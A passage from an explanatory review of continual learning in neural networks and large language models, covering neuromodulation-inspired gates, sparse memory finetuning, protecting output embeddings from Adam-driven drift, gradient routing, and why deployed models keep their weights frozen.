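The controller holds only 5 to 8% of the total weights in most tests, and a cut-down version holds 0.002% in the largest networks, so extra size is unlikely to explain the results there. They also removed each of the four signals in turn and found that every one helped. Replacing the transformer with a simpler network made little difference, as long as the same controller weights served all the units. This is better evidence for the controller than there is for ANML's gate, but it concerns how quickly the network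 learns, and the controller mostly affects what the units compute.

### How much of this is neuromodulation?

These networks work in very different ways. *Backpropamine* is closest to dopamine, since a broadcast signal multiplies the recent joint activity of two cells and can arrive late. The signal's size and sign matter, but its location does not. Velez and Clune's sources copy another property of real transmitters, which can leak out and affect every cell nearby. Nitric oxide can also pass through cell membranes. In the brain, however, the synapses for a given season would not be grouped around one source unless development or learning had put them there.

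ANML has little in common with either. Its second network is as large as the one it controls, and it gives each unit a separate value that depends on the details of a picture. The inhibitory circuits described earlier resemble this more than any diffuse chemical does, but even they have not been shown to be that precise. Two of NeuMoSync's four numbers change a unit's response function and baseline, which resembles what modulators do to a neuron's excitability, but Razavi Rohani and colleagues claim only a loose inspiration.

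In *Models of Acetylcholine and Dopamine Signals Differentially Improve Neural Representations*, both signals affect plasticity by scaling the learning rate, and they differ only in when the model releases them. This can be a reasonable way to study timing, but it does not test how the real chemicals' effects differ at a synapse.

NACA's changing balance of strengthening and weakening has firmer support, because dopamine reversed the direction of synaptic change in some of the hippocampal slices described earlier. But a rule that closely imitates a synapse can still fail to protect memories. *A survey and perspective on neuromorphic continual learning systems*, which reviews learning in brain-like hardware, notes that three-factor algorithms do not identify which parts of a network hold important information from earlier tasks.

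SpikeSuM-C avoids this problem by storing each rule in its own module. It makes the testable assumption that the nucleus releasing the modulator has separate segments, each serving its own module. Barry and Gerstner suggest the ventral tegmental area, a major source of dopamine, and parts of the thalamus, where the cells vary. The compartments of the fly's mushroom body are a clearer example, although nobody has shown that prediction errors select among them in this way. Barry and Gerstner propose recording from prediction-error neurons in an animal that moves between several contexts while measuring the size of its synapses. If the model is right, moderate errors should change the synapses and very large ones should not.

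## Confining weight changes in large language models

Most of the networks in the last section learned small tasks from scratch, so they had much less to forget than a large language model does. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on narrower sets of examples. If the later training overwrites the earlier learning, the model can lose abilities unrelated to the new examples.

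### What forgetting looks like after pretraining

Teaching a language model twenty new facts is enough to cause problems. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. One fact was that an imaginary metal melts when it gets colder. They merged each change into the weights before starting on the next fact. After the twentieth, they asked new questions about the first nineteen, such as how to turn the solid metal into a liquid.

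When the training data only repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model got 1% of these questions right. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences, it got 46% right. The varied examples helped because training on them did less damage to facts learned earlier. In another experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. It answered 8 to 9% of the questions about the first fact correctly if the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48% if they came as varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. A plasticity gate would also act during the later training.

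The model usually kept some trace of a fact it had forgotten. In 54 cases, it had learned a fact by repetition and later failed every question about it. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability the model gave to a sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of that rise remained after the model could no longer answer the questions. The 1989 arithmetic network likewise relearned its old sums faster than it learned new ones.

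O'Neill and colleagues also tried to keep successive weight changes from overlapping. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter. A penalty pushed each new adapter to respond to different input directions from the earlier ones. This cut the overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to matter. The adapters barely overlapped even without the penalty, so the interference probably arose in some other way.

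The amount of forgetting also depends on where one measures it. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of classification tasks and calculated backward transfer in three ways. Forgetting was often severe at the model's own output layer. A new classifier trained on the activity of the frozen layers below recovered nearly all the old tasks. A measure of how well that activity still separated the categories, without any trained classifier, showed an intermediate amount of forgetting.

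Retraining only the output layer closed 96 to 99% of the gap to joint training for models that had used replay or learned to imitate their earlier versions, and about three-quarters of the gap for plain sequential training. The first measure is the fair one for a finished product, since users get the model's actual output layer, and the other two help locate the damage.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. Hou and colleagues describe TRACE, a benchmark that trains models on a sequence of new tasks. The models lost some of their general ability and safety training, and became worse at following instructions.

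### Sparse memory finetuning

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same feedforward layers and uses all their weights, so a change made for one fact can affect everything else. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, changed both the feedforward layer and the rule for updating it. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced the feedforward part of the twelfth of its 22 layers with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model reads the slot, and a value, which holds what the slot contributes.

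For each token, the layer turns the current activity into a query and compares it with the keys. It does this four times in parallel, picks the 32 best matches each time, and adds a weighted average of their values to the model's activity. Each token therefore reads at most 128 slots.

Before fine-tuning, a program runs the model on 1,000 random batches of general text and records which slots each batch reads. When a batch of new data arrives, the program gives every slot $i$ a score:

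$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $n(i)$ is how many of them read it. Search engines use the same formula to find words that are frequent in one document and rare in others. If a slot that helps with grammar receives 3% of the reads in the new batch, but all 1,000 background batches also read it, the logarithm is zero and so is the score. A slot that receives 0.1% of the reads, and that nine background batches read, scores 0.001 × 4.6 = 0.0046.

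The program then changes only the values of the $t$ slots with the highest scores. All the slots that the model reads still contribute to its answer, so this is a plasticity gate in the strict sense. The program chooses these slots from a record of which ones the new and general texts use, so nobody has to mark where one task ends and the next begins.

In the main test, the models learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, each from a batch of paraphrases. For the sparse method, $t$ was 500. The researchers then tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions unrelated to the training, and scored the answers with F1, which is based on how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

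| Method | What can change | Fall in F1 on the old questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | All weights | 89% |
| LoRA | Adapters beside the frozen weights | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 500 of a million slots per batch | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. A memory layer alone was not enough to limit forgetting, since the model learned about as much but forgot more when the researchers updated every slot that a batch read. Choosing the most-read slots without considering general text also caused more forgetting, and the difference widened when only 50 slots could change. The model also forgot significantly more when the program compared each batch with the other trivia questions instead of general text, because this comparison did not identify the slots that pretraining relied on.

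The background record never changes during fine-tuning, so a slot that has just stored a new fact still looks unused, and the next fact can overwrite it. If each fact opened 500 slots at random, a slot used for the first fact would have a 39% chance of reopening during the other 999. The damage in this test was tolerable, since the model still scored above 0.7 out of 1 on the trivia facts.

The gap shows more clearly in a larger model. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained a 48-layer model on seven tasks in sequence. The model came with a memory table indexed by short runs of tokens. When only the table could change, the model's internal responses to general mathematical text shifted by 26% and did not drift further after the first task. They shifted by 97% with a single adapter that kept training, and by 64% with a new adapter merged after each task. The table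 thus protected what the model knew from pretraining, but it learned difficult tasks less well, and later tasks damaged earlier ones about as much as with the single adapter. The merged adapters kept the learned tasks best.

Most existing models have no memory layer, so Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added three to a small pretrained model. This damaged the model at first, and they trained the new layers on general conversations until it recovered. Sparse updates again caused less forgetting than full finetuning. Goyal and colleagues also tried a second score for choosing slots, based on how far a slot's share of the reads exceeds its usual share. It helped with one set of questions but caused slightly more forgetting with another, so it is still unclear which signal is best.

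### The rows of words that never appear

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found which weights to target by searching for those responsible for forgetting. They continued training pretrained models on 40 million tokens of Korean text, without any of the original data, and measured how much the loss rose on English and code. They repeated the training many times, freezing a different group of weights each time. If freezing a group reduced the forgetting, changes in that group had been causing it.

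Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings, the model's last table of weights, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In five models, freezing the part of this table with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31 to 51% without impairing the learning of Korean. Freezing weights with similarly small gradients in the body of the model barely reduced forgetting, and freezing body weights with larger gradients reduced the new learning by up to 41%.

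The affected rows belong to tokens that are rare in the new text. To choose the next token, the model compares its final activity $h$ with each row $w_t$ and converts the results into probabilities $p_t$ that add up to 1. The slope of the loss for a row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - y_t)\,h$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. If an English word never appears in the Korean text, its $y_t$ is always 0, so every step pushes its score down a little. In the small networks described earlier, silent units kept their weights. Here, the row of an absent word keeps changing, because the model always gives that word some probability.

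These pushes are tiny, but they consistently go the same way, and the usual training algorithm magnifies them. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. For a steady gradient of size $g$, the step is about

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{g+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. A weight with $g = 10^{-5}$ takes 99.9% of a full step, and one with $g = 5\times10^{-8}$ takes 83%, although its gradient is 200 times smaller. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output table alone. The second weight then takes only 0.05% of a full step, and the rest of the model trains as before.

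The table below gives the rise in loss on the old material, in nats, with and without this change. A rise of 0.664 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls by almost half.

| Model | Ordinary training | Output table protected | Forgetting removed | Change in new learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
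| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

These seven settings were stable, but the eighth model, with 160 million weights, collapsed at its best learning rate, and the method worked only at lower rates. The result for Pythia-410M is also less reliable than it looks. Over six runs instead of three, the protection removed 32.7% of the forgetting and new learning fell by 7%, because two of the runs went badly.

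The protection has to be in place during training. Han and colleagues also tried to repair three models afterward by removing the drift shared by the rows of absent tokens. The best version reversed 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting. Smaller changes in each row had partly compensated for the shared drift, so removing it left those changes with nothing to compensate for. Kim and colleagues recovered much more by retraining the output layer, but this required examples of the old tasks.

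This is a target-specific gate on plasticity. It stops particular rows from changing, but those rows still produce scores as before. Two more direct versions worked about as well. One froze the rows of all tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new text, and the other updated a row only when its token appeared in the current batch. All three use only the new data, whereas elastic weight consolidation needs the old data to estimate which weights matter. It also matters which weights are frozen. In Qwen2.5, freezing random rows removed 12.1% of the forgetting but reduced learning by 4.5%, while freezing the same number of weights with the smallest gradients removed 42.7% of the forgetting without reducing learning. That agrees with Hiratani's finding that random plasticity gates do little.

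Masse and colleagues took the idea for their gate from experiments on mice. Han and colleagues, who had no such model, found their target by freezing parts of the network and measuring the effect. That target depends on how softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) interacts with the optimizer Adam, an interaction with no obvious counterpart in a brain.

Which weights to freeze also depends on the data. When the new material was English instructions, which use familiar words, freezing the output table removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two Pythia models tested, because most of the forgetting now came from the body. Freezing the feedforward layers removed 28 to 45% of the forgetting across three models but reduced new learning by 4 to 15%, since the same weights were storing the new material. The share of the old text's words that are rare in the new text can help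 predict forgetting before training starts. Within each model, forgetting rose with this share, from mathematics to code to Korean. The invented facts in the Qwen3 experiment were in English, so protecting the output rows would probably have helped little there.

### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

A programmer can also decide in advance which weights each piece of data may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by leaving the forward pass alone and blocking parts of the backward pass. If a unit's activity is $a$ and its mask for the current example is $m$, the program passes on

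$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where "stop" keeps the number but blocks the gradient. The result equals $a$ whatever $m$ is, so the network's answer is the same. With $m = 0$, however, no learning signal travels back through that unit.

They wanted to put knowledge where they could find it and, if necessary, delete it. In one test, they added extra units to a small model and trained it on children's stories. For selected words in stories about forests and trees, they updated mainly the extra units. They then deleted those units and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. Afterward the model was poor at forest stories, and further training did not easily restore the ability.

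Routing worked even when some of the relevant data had no labels. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token for "California" to one dimension of the model's internal activity, but the unrouted tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also came to align with that dimension. The researchers call this effect absorption. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, absorption made routing work better than removing the labeled stories from the training data.

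Later versions gate the weights more precisely. Blocking a unit's gradient also distorts learning in earlier layers and lets some weights change that should stay fixed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) therefore masks the gradients of the weights themselves. While the model trains on ordinary data, the method sets the removable weights to zero so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

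Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with up to 5 billion weights and a small removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A company could switch on the virology module only for approved users. On synthetic stories, they measured performance as the fraction of ordinary training that would give the same loss. The modular model scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, and separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. For one removed topic, the modular model scored 0.61 and the filtered-data model scored 0.65. The modular method took one training run instead of five.

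None of this work tests forgetting, because the general and special data are mixed throughout training. Roland and colleagues also left the gate partly open, so special data could still change the shared weights in 30 to 50% of batches. Opening the gate further makes the model better at the special subject, but makes that subject harder to separate from the rest of the model. Hiratani's model showed the same trade-off between transfer and separation.

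*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses forgetting to weaken hazardous knowledge in models made of many "experts", of which each token uses only a few. The method adds a few removable experts, and hazardous text can update only those. Ordinary text trains the original experts without using the new ones, and the hazardous knowledge that the original experts already held gradually decays.

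Routing could in principle protect old abilities if training on each new subject changed only that subject's module and the shared weights stayed frozen. Someone would still have to label the data, and the modules would have to work together when active at the same time. Roland and colleagues found that their modules did, but they had trained the shared weights to work with the modules and had general data available.

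### Do large models need a gate?

Developers already train language models in several stages on very different kinds of data, and the models still work. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that these pipelines would fail if each stage erased the last. One explanation is that in wider networks, the gradients of different tasks are sparser and closer to orthogonal, so a learning step on one task interferes less with the others. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and this benefit grows with the size of the model.

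The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Hou and colleagues cite a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which forgetting got worse as the models grew. In Han and colleagues' experiments, forgetting fell from 0.664 nats in the model with 410 million weights to 0.101 in the one with 12 billion. But all the models trained on the same amount of Korean, so the 12-billion model had about a thirtieth as much new text per weight as the 410-million one. In a longer run, forgetting in the 12-billion model grew from 0.044 nats after 40 million tokens to 0.076 after 160 million. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore be only a delay in forgetting.

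Replay is a second reason to doubt that gates are necessary. A developer who has the original data can mix some of it into the new training data. Hou and colleagues used a small share of old text and raised the learning rate again at the start of each stage. Their models, of up to 10 billion weights, learned new collections of text with almost no loss on the old. Replay requires little extra training for a few large updates, but the amount grows with how much the model must remember, and people who fine-tune someone else's open model seldom have its training data. Replay can also be combined with a gate. In Qwen2.5, 1% replay removed 27.7% of the forgetting, protecting the output table removed 69.5%, and the two together removed 79.8%.

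The third argument is that a model can learn without changing its weights. It can read documents in its context (the text it can consider at one time), keep notes that people can read or delete, and look up material when needed. "Teaching AI to learn", a 2026 article in the AI news publication *Transformer*, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

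Those who think weight updates are necessary reply that notes suit facts better than skills. Lin and colleagues concede that retrieval is the natural solution for the facts in their experiments, but they doubt it would work for coding or reasoning, where it is hard to say what the model should look up. They want models to absorb lessons from their mistakes instead of storing each episode. Context is also limited, so a model cannot read all its accumulated notes before each task, which a human expert does not need to do.

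The essay on the real problems takes a middle position, that forgetting is much reduced and that weak transfer is the larger problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and language models do this less reliably. The essay suggests that notes, retrieval and occasional distillation, which trains the model to answer without its notes as it would with them, might be enough. But distillation changes the weights, so it can cause forgetting too. In the Qwen3 experiment, models that learned the twenty facts this way correctly answered between 13 and 31% of the questions about earlier facts, fewer than models trained directly on varied examples.

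Existing benchmarks cannot settle the dispute. Most of the tests above use facts, classification or next-word prediction, and TRACE measures what a model loses during a series of training tasks. An agent that works for months needs a different test. In a comment on the essay, a researcher behind cl-eval, a paper on evaluation, divides continual learning into three levels (context, external memory and weight changes) and argues that it requires rethinking evaluation. A useful comparison would give the same stream of work to an agent that keeps notes and to one that also updates its weights, at equal cost. It would measure whether each does later jobs better because of earlier ones, and whether either has lost abilities that the jobs did not use.

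### What deployed systems do

As of late 2026, developers still normally freeze a language model's weights after training, as Downes noted in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is usually consulting stored notes. According to Transformer, developers freeze the weights because hostile users could teach a model bad behavior if every conversation changed them, and even well-meaning users might make it forget its training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid if the weights changed afterward.

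The weights do change between versions, when developers train the model further and test the result before release. Cursor, which makes coding software, has trained its Composer model on user data and released updates as often as every five hours. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, which trains a separate adapter for each customer and leaves the shared weights unchanged.

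Google's HOPE, a model with about a billion weights, has some layers that update quickly in response to new information and others that update slowly to preserve the old. Its tests did not cover learning new skills in real settings. The paper Downes discusses, by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, describes a model with 27 billion weights that can adjust them itself. The researchers tested it by damaging it and having it repair the fault, and larger models did this better.
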